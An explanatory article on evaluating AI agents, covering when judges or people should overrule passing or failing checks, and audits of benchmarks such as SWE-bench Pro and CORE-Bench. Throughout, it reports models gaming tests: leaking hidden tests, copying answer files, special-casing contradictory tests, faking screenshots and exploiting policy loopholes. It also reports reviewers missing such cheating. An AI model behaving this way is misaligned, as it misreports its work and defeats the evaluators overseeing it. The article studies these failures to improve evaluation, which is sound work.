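Predicting which flaw a model will exploit requires testing the model as well as the judge, because a flaw that the model never triggers earns no reward, however large it is. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures how often the judge passes each kind of bad answer and how often the untrained model produces it. In four training runs where a rule blocked one kind of bad answer, predictions based on both measurements correctly named the flaw that the model came to exploit in three runs, while predictions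 based on the judge's false-pass rates alone did so in none.

This helps explain why the model in Huang and colleagues' study did not exploit the general-purpose judge in training, even though that judge was also easy to fool in direct tests. They suspect that their model was too weak to find the flaws. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* compared a fine-tuned judge with the model it came from, using three training runs for each. The model being trained exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. A single run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

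Most of this work concerns answers to questions, but *PROBE* (2026) gives an example with agents that use tools. It trains an auditor, a model that tries to make another agent break its policies, and bases part of the auditor's reward on violations that a judge reports. For a rule against changing data without the user's confirmation, the judge's reports rose from 133 to 302 over training, but a deterministic check confirmed none of them. The judge was wrongly failing the audited agent, and training rewarded the auditor for each of these errors.

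A stronger judge can help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical answers with two judges and measured progress on a separate health benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the benchmark score peaked at round 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by round 450, while with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B it was still improving at the end of training.

It is less clear whether a judge should reason before giving its verdict. Huang and colleagues had the most success with xVerify, which gives a verdict directly. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that small judges that reasoned were exploited less severely than ones that did not, although quality eventually declined with both. The best design may depend on the task, since Huang and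 colleagues' judges compared a short answer with a reference, while the other paper's tasks had no checkable answer.

### When is an upward override worth the risk?

The benefit of letting a judge overturn the rule's fail verdicts depends largely on how many good attempts the rule fails. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, 300 of them good, and the rule passes 93% of the good ones. A judge that approves 60% of the remaining 21 recovers about 13. If it also passes 1% of the 700 bad attempts, it adds 7 false passes. But if 20 of the bad attempts contain a trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time, it adds about 18 more false passes and makes more errors than it corrects.

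If the rule recognised only 47% of the good attempts, as in Huang and colleagues' science data, the same judge would recover about 95 of them, and the override would be well worth using at the start of training. But each reward makes the trick more common, so the 20 attempts that use it could become 200. The advantage lasts only if the model rarely produces what the judge wrongly accepts, or if someone notices the increase and stops.

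*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, likewise concludes that the harm depends less on a grader's error rate than on whether the model can find and repeat the error, but cautions that the evidence is strong only in a narrow set of settings.

Training can remove some false fails without a judge. An agent trained on the state check from Run D could learn to write "resolved" instead of "closed", with no loss to the customer. Maths answers take many forms, so learning one format isn't enough, and in Xu and colleagues' experiments the rule still wrongly failed about 20% of attempts on average.

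Huang and colleagues recommend using a rule alone when it has both high precision and high recall, and otherwise adding a model judge after the rule. A team that adds a judge should first test it with empty and nonsensical answers. The team should also regularly compare the rewards with scores from a second grader that doesn't affect them, because that comparison exposed the collapse in Huang and colleagues' runs.

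The rule in those experiments stayed reliable because a maths answer has to match a reference value. Tests of an agent's work often cover much less of what it did, and models can exploit them too. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists format, length and gaps in test cases among the things a model can exploit to satisfy a rule without solving the task.

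## When should a passing check be overruled?

A passing check shows only that its condition held, so an evaluator may still have good reason to fail the run. The agent may have cheated or broken a rule that no check covered, or the tests may have been too limited to catch a wrong result. The check may have worked as intended in each case, so the grounds for overruling it have to come from other evidence.

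### Three ways to count a cheating run

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, had to decide how to count cheating when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to improve the result. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

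METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on the same agent software, and its estimate depended heavily on how it counted the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

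METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs left it with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

Excluding runs where the model cheated isn't neutral. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are excluded and 80% if they count as successes. The 50% figure assumes that the model would have done as well on the six tasks where it cheated as on the four where it didn't. That figure is too high if the model cheated because it was stuck, but it may be too low if the model cheated because the shortcut was quicker, since it might have solved most of the six honestly.

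The passes should be overruled because a model that copies the answer from hidden source code has not done the task. But copying is weak evidence that the model couldn't have done the task itself. METR used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would test those abilities more directly.

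### Who decides that a run was cheating?

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR does not explain how it flagged the runs or who made the final decision. Its earlier work suggests that it used a mixture of software, models and people. For a dataset of agent transcripts, METR (2025) found unprompted misbehaviour through anomalous scores, keyword searches and manual review of 2,690 runs. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses using a language model to identify cheating, with people reviewing the runs it flags.

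CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had evaluated too many models and benchmarks to read every transcript, so it also used model reviewers. Each reviewer received a rubric listing the known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, and a general category for anything else. The reviewer could also separately flag an "unintended solution", which is useful because an approach the task's author didn't foresee may still be legitimate.

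Even a careful reader can find it hard to decide whether an agent cheated. In one of METR's programming tasks, agents often assumed they had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, but there were no answers to read. METR counted this as reward hacking, its term for such cheating, but acknowledged that it might not really be cheating. Whether to overrule a pass also depends on whether the attempt to cheat produced it. If an agent looks for an answer file, finds nothing and then solves the task properly, the attempt is worth reporting, but the result is still correct.

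### Tests that only a cheat can pass

To measure how much cheating reviewers miss, researchers need runs known to contain it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) obtained them by altering tests in two coding benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written task. For example, the task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. An honest solution fails this test, but an agent can pass it by adding a line that treats 7 as a special case.

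One version of the benchmark changed a single expected value in a test, and the other kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. The agents' instructions told them to follow the written task, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a faulty one. Any pass therefore broke the instructions, and code could identify it without anyone judging the agent's motives. Some agents passed both contradictory tests by creating an object that compared as equal to anything. Others counted the calls to their function and changed the answer on the second call.

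GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems are shorter and usually involve a single file, it passed only 2.9% of those with one changed value. Agents also cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, so cheating does not simply mean that a task is too hard for the model.

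On the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the corresponding SWE-bench tasks, letting it stop and ask for human help reduced the rate from 54% to 9%. METR also believes that wording affects how often models cheat. Evaluators can therefore prevent many of these disputes by giving the agent an acceptable way to report a faulty task.

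Zhong and colleagues then had two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, read the transcripts to find the cheating. The models detected 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 detected 42% to 50% and Opus 4 detected 57% to 65%. In one run that Opus 4 missed, the task was to stop using outdated names for database settings, but the altered test required the program to prefer an old name. The agent did what the test required and called it "backward compatibility", and Opus 4 accepted the explanation.

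Newer reviewers may do better, but these results show how many false passes an audit can miss. If the judge can only lower grades, the runs it misses keep the grade the check gave them.

### Canary cases

A canary case is an impossible test placed in an otherwise ordinary set. No honest agent should pass it, so a pass suggests that the agent had access to the answers. Wahi recommends canaries after finding one by accident in PROCTOR's suite of 47 contract cases. The case mistakenly required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation.

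Agents passed all 47 cases by copying the expected answers from files left by earlier evaluations. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would output the "exact string" it had found. When Wahi removed the files and reran the agent in a clean environment, it passed 32 cases (68.1%). Across six suites, runs with access to the answers all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

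The clean environment also removed all the agent's tools, so the answer files may not explain the whole difference on the contract suite. Some agents without tools got stuck trying to call them until Wahi added a prominent instruction not to. The original passes came from a model judge that compared each answer with a written expectation, but a deterministic check for the expected text would have passed the copied answers too.

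A passed canary is a good reason to distrust all the results, but it doesn't show which other passes were undeserved. If the clean run is a fair guide, the agent could have earned about two-thirds of those other passes. The sensible response is to void the results, find the leak and run the suite again. Wahi likewise uses a passed canary to trigger an audit before anyone relies on the score.

The required answer must also be very hard to guess. If the only possible answers are "compliant" and "non-compliant", an honest agent will pass the canary about half the time by chance. Wahi acknowledges that an agent that copies only some of the answers may also avoid the canary. Canaries should stay out of the cases used to improve a prompt, because optimising the prompt to pass them might teach the agent to report harmless full stops.

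### Auditing the run as well as the result

Some cheating is visible only in the record of how the agent produced its result. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 tasks that require both graphical programs and the command line. Agents often had to provide screenshots of their work, and some used a graphics library to draw a fake one. A check that the image file exists and has a plausible size would pass the fake.

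The benchmark's judge is GPT-5.5, which can open files, view images and run commands. It checks the results and the agent's actions for nine kinds of cheating, all of which had occurred in pilot runs. These include writing the expected measurements straight into a report, cropping one screenshot to present it as several, and setting up a fake service that returns the required numbers.

When the agent was also GPT-5.5, this audit reduced its pass rate from 53.5% (61 tasks) to 33.3% (38 tasks). Pass rates for the four GPT models in the comparison fell by 10.3 to 20.2 percentage points. But the unaudited score also came from a judge, which saw only the files that the agent delivered. The result therefore shows how much a judge's verdict can change with more evidence, but is less useful for estimating how often a coded check should be overruled.

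Unlike the unaudited judge, the audited one could see the agent's actions and was told to look for cheating. Some of the lost passes may therefore have been honest mistakes that only the actions revealed. Li and colleagues consider the reductions lower bounds because they told every agent not to fake evidence and offered an honest alternative. An agent that couldn't take a screenshot could leave a note explaining why and lose credit only for that item. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the judge's accusations were correct.

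### When the tests were too thin

A wrong result can also pass without any cheating. A patch may work on the inputs the tests cover and fail on others. Jain and colleagues also found a few SWE-bench problems whose model-written tests favoured wrong patches over right ones. A judge may flag a possible fault in such a patch, but judges are often wrong about code, so its flag is a poor reason to overrule a test that has run.

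The best evidence for overruling a passing check is a counterexample, meaning a new test that a known correct solution passes and the disputed patch fails. A model can propose the test, but the result comes from running it, which anyone can repeat. The evaluator can then overrule the original check with a more thorough one, without having to trust the model's opinion of the patch. If a judge flags a possible fault but can't find an input that triggers it, the evaluator has much less reason to fail the run.

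New tests need to be checked too, especially when a model writes them. Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write their contradictory tests, then ran the SWE-bench ones against both the original correct patch and the unrepaired program. Every test should have failed on both, but 8.8% of the tests with one changed value and 3.4% of those with a contradiction passed on at least one, so the researchers removed them. A team that adds tests to overrule a pass should be at least as careful, because a faulty test could fail good work.

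Counterexamples also help when thin tests and cheating are hard to tell apart. If a patch returns the right answer only for the exact values in the tests, the agent might have done this deliberately or misunderstood how general the solution had to be. The patch will fail a test with new values either way. Cheating isn't limited to impossible tasks. Zhong and colleagues read some of the runs that their reviewers had flagged on the unaltered benchmarks and found that most did involve cheating, including special cases and edited tests.

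After adding a new test, the evaluator should apply it to every stored run of the task. Applying it only to the disputed run would hold agents that attract more suspicion to a stricter standard than their competitors. The test should also check something the task asked for, since otherwise it may reject correct work.

A test can't easily show everything that matters about a patch. The code might work but be too confusing for the program's maintainers to accept. If the task asked only for a working repair, confusing code is a good reason to report a separate quality score but a weak reason to change the pass to a fail.

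### Breaches that the checks did not cover

In Run C of the refund example, the agent's only fault is a false promise about when the money will arrive. No additional database check would catch this, so the evaluator needs a grader that can interpret the promise and compare it with the policy.

CXBench gives the best indication of how much such a grader can change. Yu and colleagues tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks, a total of 840 runs. Code checked whether each run reached the right outcome and followed certain rules about step order, tool permissions and customer confirmation. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, assessed requirements that depended on meaning, such as whether the agent had given a required notice or made a misleading promise. The agents reached the right outcome in 582 runs, which divide as follows.

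| Process rules checked by code | Model judge | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 116 |
| Pass | Fail | 329 |
| Fail | Pass | 38 |
| Fail | Fail | 99 |

The code checks alone would have passed 445 of the runs. The judge vetoed 329 of those, almost three-quarters, so the reliability of the final score depends mainly on whether the vetoes were right. If the judge could also overrule a failed check, the 38 runs in the third row would become passes, increasing the number of successful runs by about a third.

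The process rules also need examination, because a veto based on a rule that doesn't fit the task can make a reasonable agent look much worse than it is. In most of the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the agent prepared a request and the system submitted it after the customer confirmed. When they let GPT-5.4 submit requests directly, only 1 of its 120 runs passed both outcome and process, but the graders were still applying rules against direct submission. Without those rules, 22 runs passed, compared with 25 under the usual arrangement.

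### Why the judge's fail deserves more trust than its pass

One expert reviewed 120 runs by a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, and agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 fail verdicts (95.4% precision) but only 23 of its 33 pass verdicts (69.7%). On these figures, a judge allowed to overrule passing checks would be wrong about one in twenty times it did so. Letting it overrule failing checks would mean relying on its pass verdicts, which the expert disagreed with almost a third of the time.

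If the judge made mistakes at these rates on the 445 runs that passed all the coded checks, about 15 of its 329 vetoes were wrong, and about a third of the 116 runs it passed should have failed. This estimate is rough, and the true error rates could easily be higher. The researchers had used the 120 runs to improve the judge, only one expert labelled them, and all of them came from one agent.

The difference in precision also depends on how many runs were bad. The expert failed 93 of the 120 runs, so a judge that failed every run would have been right 77.5% of the time. The judge passed 85.2% of the good runs and 10.8% of the bad ones. Keeping those rates fixed while changing the share of good runs gives the following results.

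| Share of runs that are good | Judge's fails that are right | Judge's passes that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5% (the expert's sample) | 95% | 70% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |
| 80% | 60% | 97% |

The case for the veto therefore weakens as agents improve. If 80% of runs were good, two in five of this judge's fail verdicts would be wrong, and a team should want stronger evidence before accepting them.

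The last column doesn't support upward overrides for good agents, because it covers all runs, not just the disputed ones. With a sound check that fails 1% of good runs and 20% of bad ones, the earlier formula gives a disputed run only about a 10% chance of being good in the expert's sample. If 80% of runs were good, the chance would still be only about 61%, far below the 97% in the table. A weaker check could justify more trust in the judge's approval, but the high precision of the judge's fail verdicts is not a reason to trust its approvals.

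### What evidence should a veto require?

A judge should have to cite evidence when it reports a failure. In CXBench, each finding includes the requirement, the verdict and a reference to a numbered event in the transcript. For Run C, the judge could quote the promise of money tomorrow and the policy's period of five to ten working days. Code can catch invented evidence by confirming that both quotations appear in the transcript, and a person can then check the contradiction in seconds.

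Omissions are harder to prove because there is nothing to quote. If the judge reports that an agent failed to give a notice, it should identify the point by which the notice was due. A reviewer should then read everything before that point, because the judge might have missed a notice with unfamiliar wording.

WeaveBench's judge can accuse an agent of cheating only if it quotes the evidence word for word and also states a confidence of at least 0.85. This should discourage speculative accusations, but a model's stated confidence isn't necessarily the probability that it is right. An evaluator can check this by comparing the accusations with human verdicts. If the stated confidence is accurate, the cost rule from earlier implies that a threshold of 0.85 makes sense when a wrong accusation is almost six times as harmful as a missed cheat. If missed cheats are more harmful than that ratio implies,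 the threshold should be lower.

When cheating is rare, a larger share of a reviewer's accusations will be wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of cheating passes and wrongly accuses 2% of honest ones. If 300 of 1,000 passes involve cheating, about 7% of its accusations will be wrong. If only 10 do, it will make about 26 accusations, of which 20 will be wrong. A person can easily read all 26 before any grade changes.

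When there are too many accusations to read, people should review a random sample. If 50 accusations all prove correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The reviewers should also sample runs that nobody accused, to find what the judge misses. Li and colleagues had people check their judge, but they describe the checking inconsistently, as an audit of sampled verdicts in one place and a spot check of every verdict in another. Neither description gives the share of accusations that the reviewers rejected.

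A second judge can help identify doubtful cases. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra as the judge on 720 of their runs, the combined process verdict changed on about 56. The overall pass rate moved by less than one percentage point, so a team comparing only the totals would hardly notice. A person should review runs on which the judges disagree before the veto becomes final.

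Wrongly accusing a model of cheating can do more harm than taking away one pass. In WeaveBench, an accusation reduces the run's score to zero, even if most of the work was good. The two best models on the benchmark's standard agent software, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, passed 40 and 38 tasks, so three wrong accusations against GPT-5.5 would have been enough to put them in the wrong order. A public claim that a model cheated can also damage its developer's reputation in a way that an ordinary failure doesn't.

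Evaluators can limit the damage by keeping the original pass on record, stating the reason for the override and publishing the score with and without it, as METR did. They should also avoid calling a run cheating when they can show only that the result was wrong. Human review of flagged runs can be easy when a model openly describes what it is doing, but it may become less dependable. METR warned in 2025 that it might lose confidence in its own manual review.

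## When is a failed check wrong, and who may reverse it?

A failed check is wrong when the run did what the written task asked and the check required something else. In Run D of the refund example, the company accepts "closed" as the status of a settled case, but the check accepts only "resolved". Well-known benchmarks contain enough such faults that a fail isn't trustworthy just because code produced it. But correcting the faults can introduce a new bias if evaluators apply the corrections to one agent's runs and not another's.

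### How often tests reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove such faults from SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, done that February, of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team verified every fault they reported.

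The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). For 49, the tests were too narrow and required code details that a correct fix doesn't need. For 26, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour not specified in the description. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The task in one of the narrow cases is to change a program that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer happened to write but the description never mentions. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails at the import, before the tests run its code. In one of the wide cases, the original programmer fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

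The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and wrong fails are more common among those. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 outside OpenAI's sample may contain more. If an honest agent could pass none of the 82, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure improvement.

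Some models passed the unfair tests anyway, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these problems needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. A test that requires unstated details can therefore reward a model for being trained on the answer and fail one that wrote a correct fix without that help.

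OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later audited it too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents that could run the tests then examined those tasks repeatedly, and a researcher read their findings and counted 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were counted as broken based on their labels (34.1%). Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

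"Broken" here covers both tasks that fail correct work and tasks that pass incomplete work. Three of the four main types tend to fail correct work: overly strict tests, prompts that omit requirements the tests enforce, and prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth is low coverage, where the tests check too little to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers most often chose low coverage as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the agents' review.

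The scores also show that models can pass some broken tasks. The best model passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Low test coverage can explain about 69 of these passes at most. On the other broken tasks it passed, the model may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code, guessed them or remembered them. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

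### Faults in other benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, used a checklist to assess ten popular benchmarks for outcome validity and task validity. Outcome validity means that a passing grade indicates success on the task. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark claims to measure. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in outcome validity, and seven had faults in task validity.

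Zhu and colleagues' clearest case of false fails is OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs. Some of its checks find information on a live web page by its position in the page's code. Websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. They estimate that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. This is the largest drop the fault could have caused for any agent, because the broken tasks make up about 28% of the section.

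In most of the other errors they measured, the check instead passed work that should have failed. In τ-bench's airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its random tests varied the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data.

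A team that investigates only fails will find correct runs that were wrongly failed, as in OSWorld, but miss incorrect runs that were wrongly passed, as in τ-bench. Fails still deserve attention, because coded rules recognised only 55.9% of successful runs on web tasks in *AgentRewardBench*.

### Requirements missing from the instructions

CORE-Bench shows how a check can be too strict by accident. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an account by the benchmark's developers, reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 78% when they replaced their own scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Correcting the grading then raised the score to 95%, which accounts for about a third of the total improvement.

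The developers had tried to allow for rounding and random variation. They ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth result should usually fall. With three results, the usual formula for that interval is

m ± 4.3 × s × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ m ± 5s,

where m is the average of the results and s is their standard deviation. Results of 96.0, 96.1 and 96.2 give a range of roughly 95.6 to 96.6. But if the program produces 96.124991 every time, s is zero and the range shrinks to a single number, so an answer of 96.12 fails. The allowance for error disappeared on exactly those tasks whose results were easiest to reproduce.

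The developers also found tasks with more than one reasonable interpretation. They regraded eight of Opus 4.5's answers as correct and removed a task whose dataset was no longer online. They write that such faults were much less apparent when they built the benchmark and the best agents scored around 20%. Stronger agents often solved a task by a correct method the developers hadn't anticipated.

Formatting can matter, though, and Zhu and colleagues treat a breach of a stated format as a real failure. If the instructions had asked for six decimal places because another program needed them, failing 96.12 would have been correct. The same applies to file locations. Anthropic reports that some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, asked for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one place. Adding a sentence to the instructions that gives the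 location would make those tests fair.

A set of tasks written by METR had a more damaging mismatch. The instructions asked agents to optimise a result to a stated threshold, but the grading required them to exceed it. In code, the difference can be as small as

score ≥ threshold and score > threshold.

An agent that reached the threshold and stopped, as instructed, failed the task. According to Anthropic, this penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal scored better. METR (2026) later revised its task suite, changing or removing tasks mainly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat on them. It then re-estimated 14 models' results on the new suite.

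### A loophole that helped the customer

In each of those cases, a careful reader of the instructions could say whether the run had succeeded. A flight-booking run on τ²-bench is harder to judge. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to solve the customer's problem. The run failed the evaluation as written, but Anthropic considers the agent's solution better for the user.

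The argument for passing the run is that the agent stayed within the wording of the policy it was given. The check compares the final database with one that the benchmark's authors expected, but the rules given to the agent did not include that expectation. Zhu and colleagues advise that a state check accept every state a successful run could reach. If the policy permits a second route to a solution, a check that accepts only one result is incomplete.

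The argument for failing the run is that an airline's agent also works for the airline. A human employee who repeatedly split a $150 refund into two $75 payments to stay under a $100 limit would please customers, but the airline probably wouldn't praise the employee for creativity. Passing such runs could also encourage developers to build agents that search for gaps in their instructions, which is close to what METR counts as cheating when the gap is in a test.

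The task was to help the customer within the policy, so the reviewer should grade the agent on whether the policy allowed each step it took, not on whether the customer benefited. If the wording clearly allowed every step, the fail is wrong, and the policy's author should close the loophole for future runs. If the wording supports both readings, the fairest course is to void the task for every agent until the author clarifies it. A model judge is a poor choice for this decision because judges tend to overrate evidence such as a satisfied customer or a confident explanation.

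### An overlap score, a wrong label and a hidden limit

PROCTOR, Wahi's system for improving agents' prompts, produced three more kinds of doubtful fail. The first came from a check on quotations. Agents had to extract the part of a contract that broke a rule, and code compared the extract with a passage chosen by a human reviewer. Let A be the set of words in the agent's extract and B the set in the reviewer's. The extract passed if

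|A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.50,

which means that the words the two had in common made up at least half of all the words in either. Wahi found that this failed correct extracts that left out standard introductory wording or shortened a long provision with an ellipsis.

Suppose the reviewer's passage contains 100 different words, and the agent quotes only the 45 that state the obligation. The extract scores 0.45 and fails, although every word in it is right. Another agent quotes 55 words of introduction, omits the obligation, and passes with 0.55. Lowering the threshold enough to pass the first extract would still pass the second, so the fix has to change what the check measures. For example, the reviewer could mark the essential words in each passage, and the check could require them.

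The second kind came from the labels. A program converted human reviewers' comments into correct answers by looking for a particular piece of text, and labelled the contract compliant if that text was missing. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law of its jurisdiction required. The reviewer's comment described the violation, but the program labelled the agreement compliant, so the agent failed for reporting the missing clauses. PROCTOR's optimiser then treated the correct report as a fault and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

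A model judge's review of that fail would not have helped if the judge received the same label. Wahi reports that PROCTOR's judge applied the label faithfully. Someone had to compare the label with the reviewer's original comment before an optimiser acted on the result.

The third kind came from a gate that was stricter than the rules given to the optimiser. Those rules allowed up to four changes to a prompt's instructions and three new examples at a time, but the gate's code, which Wahi had written separately, rejected any proposal with more than two changes or one example. This mismatch caused two of PROCTOR's recorded rejections. They were not clearly false fails, since the stricter limit may well have been better, and each only required another attempt. But the optimiser had followed the rules it was given. The simplest remedy is to store each limit in one file and generate both the instruction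 and the check from it, so that changing the limit updates both.

### Four ways to respond

An evaluator who suspects a false fail can let a judge change the grade, ask a person to change it, void the run, or repair the check and regrade every system. A made-up example shows how each option affects a comparison of two systems. Systems X and Y each attempt 100 tasks and actually solve 70. The check wrongly fails seven of each system's correct runs and wrongly passes five of its incorrect ones, so both score 68%.

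| Response | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 68% |
| A judge regrades all fails but is more lenient with X | 78% | 75% |
| A person regrades X's fails only | 75% | 68% |
| X's seven disputed runs are void | 73% | 68% |
| Someone repairs the false fails and regrades both systems | 75% | 75% |
| Someone repairs the false passes as well | 70% | 70% |

The judge in the second row reverses the failed check for six of the seven good runs for each system, but it also approves four of X's bad runs and one of Y's. It might approve more of X's bad runs because it shares a model family with X or because X writes more confident summaries. Letting a judge change grades is cheap and quick, and it would correct many failures caused by formatting. But the judge's mistakes can differ between systems, and replacing it later could change the scores again.

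A careful person makes fewer mistakes but can still produce an unfair comparison. In the third row, every correction is right, yet X gains a seven-point lead over an equally good system because nobody reviewed Y. Human review also takes a lot of work. The SWE-bench Pro audit had five engineers review each of 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 separate reviews.

Voiding a run takes little work once someone has found the fault, and it is the only sensible response when the task was impossible. The evaluator should then void that task for every system. Voiding only X's disputed runs would remove seven fails from X's record and leave Y's in place. Voiding the tasks for every system is fair, but it shortens the test. Removing 30% of SWE-bench Pro would leave about 512 tasks and widen the margin of error on a score by roughly a fifth. The remaining tasks might also be easier on average if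 complicated tasks are more likely to have faults.

Repairing the check is the only one of the four that also corrects future grades. Regrading stored runs with code costs almost nothing if someone kept the files and database states the check needs. Changing the instructions is expensive because the old runs followed different instructions, so the agents have to try again. One evaluation of Wahi's 100-case suite used about 45 million tokens. On the CORE-Bench leaderboard, the listed cost of running one system on all the tasks ranges from about $2 to $510.

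The fifth row of the table shows that after the repair, the comparison is fair but both scores are five points too high, because correcting only the false fails leaves the false passes in place. An evaluator who wants an accurate score as well as a fair ranking also has to examine some of the passes.

### When only one system gets a second look

The CORE-Bench leaderboard is an example of uneven review. In a May 2026 copy of *CORE-Bench Hard*, the top entry is Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, at 77.8%, with a note that manual validation raises this to 95.5%. Every other entry lists only an automated score, including the next system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code, at 62.2%.

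The percentages imply that the benchmark had 45 tasks, of which Sonnet 4.5 passed 28. If its 17 fails included correct answers to all eight tasks with faulty grading, it should have 36 passes. With the impossible task removed for both systems, Opus 4.5 would lead by about 14 points in that case, and by about 32 if Sonnet 4.5 deserved all 17 fails. Comparing 95.5% with 62.2% gives a gap of 33 points, slightly above that range.

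The leaderboard is fairly open about this. It shows the automated score as the main figure, with the validated score in brackets beneath it. The developers wanted to know whether agents had solved the benchmark, and one successful system is enough to establish that. They also note that repeated changes to the grading make comparisons over time difficult. The danger is that other people will quote the higher, validated score beside everyone else's automated scores.

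The same bias can enter when an auditor chooses which tasks to examine. OpenAI selected its 138 problems from those that o3 had trouble with, so the audit would have missed a problem that o3 solved reliably but another company's model failed because of a narrow test. This didn't distort a ranking, because OpenAI used the audit as a reason to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. If it had instead repaired only the faults it found, models that tend to fail in the same places as o3 would probably have gained the most. A fairer selection would include problems that any of several different models often fails.

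### A procedure for reversing a fail

A workable procedure can start with a model judge, because a model can read every failed run and people usually can't. When the judge flags a possible false fail, it should name the check, quote the relevant task requirement and cite the evidence that the run met it. The grade remains a fail for now, so the judge's mistakes at this stage waste a reviewer's time but don't change a score.

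A person then decides whether the run met the written specification, meaning the instructions and any policy the agent received. The person shouldn't know which model produced the run and should form a view before reading the judge's argument. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro similarly formed their own judgment from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before consulting the automated analysis. METR already divides the work this way for suspected cheating. Several human reviewers check the flagged runs and decide any change to the score, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

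It helps to have two reviewers for a disputed case. Anthropic describes a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If the reviewers read the specification carefully and still disagree, the specification is at fault, and the task should not count for any system until someone rewrites the specification.

This procedure separates Runs B and D, which have the same pair of verdicts from the checks and the judge. In Run D, the reviewer looks up the company's list of ticket statuses and finds that "closed" is valid. The maintainer of the check then changes its condition from

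status = "resolved" to status ∈ {"resolved", "closed"},

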